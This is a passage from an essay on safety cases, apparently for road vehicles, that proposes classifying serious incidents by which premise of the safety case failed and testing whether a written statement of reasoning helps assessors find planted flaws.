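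Researchers could also collect better evidence. Comparing accident rates between countries that do and do not require safety cases would be difficult, since roads, traffic and companies differ, and serious accidents are rare. The new reporting duties make a more modest study possible. After each serious incident, investigators could check whether the safety case had stated the premise that failed. If it had, the evidence for that premise was too weak or somebody ignored a warning. Otherwise, the search for gaps failed. Classifying a few dozen incidents this way would show which part of the practice most needs work, though not how many accidents the practice prevents.

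The statement of reasoning needs to be tested, and researchers could start now. They could plant flaws in a safety case, give it to a group of assessors, include the statement for only half of them, and allow everyone the same number of hours. If the assessors with the statement found no more flaws than the others, there would be little reason to require developers to write one.
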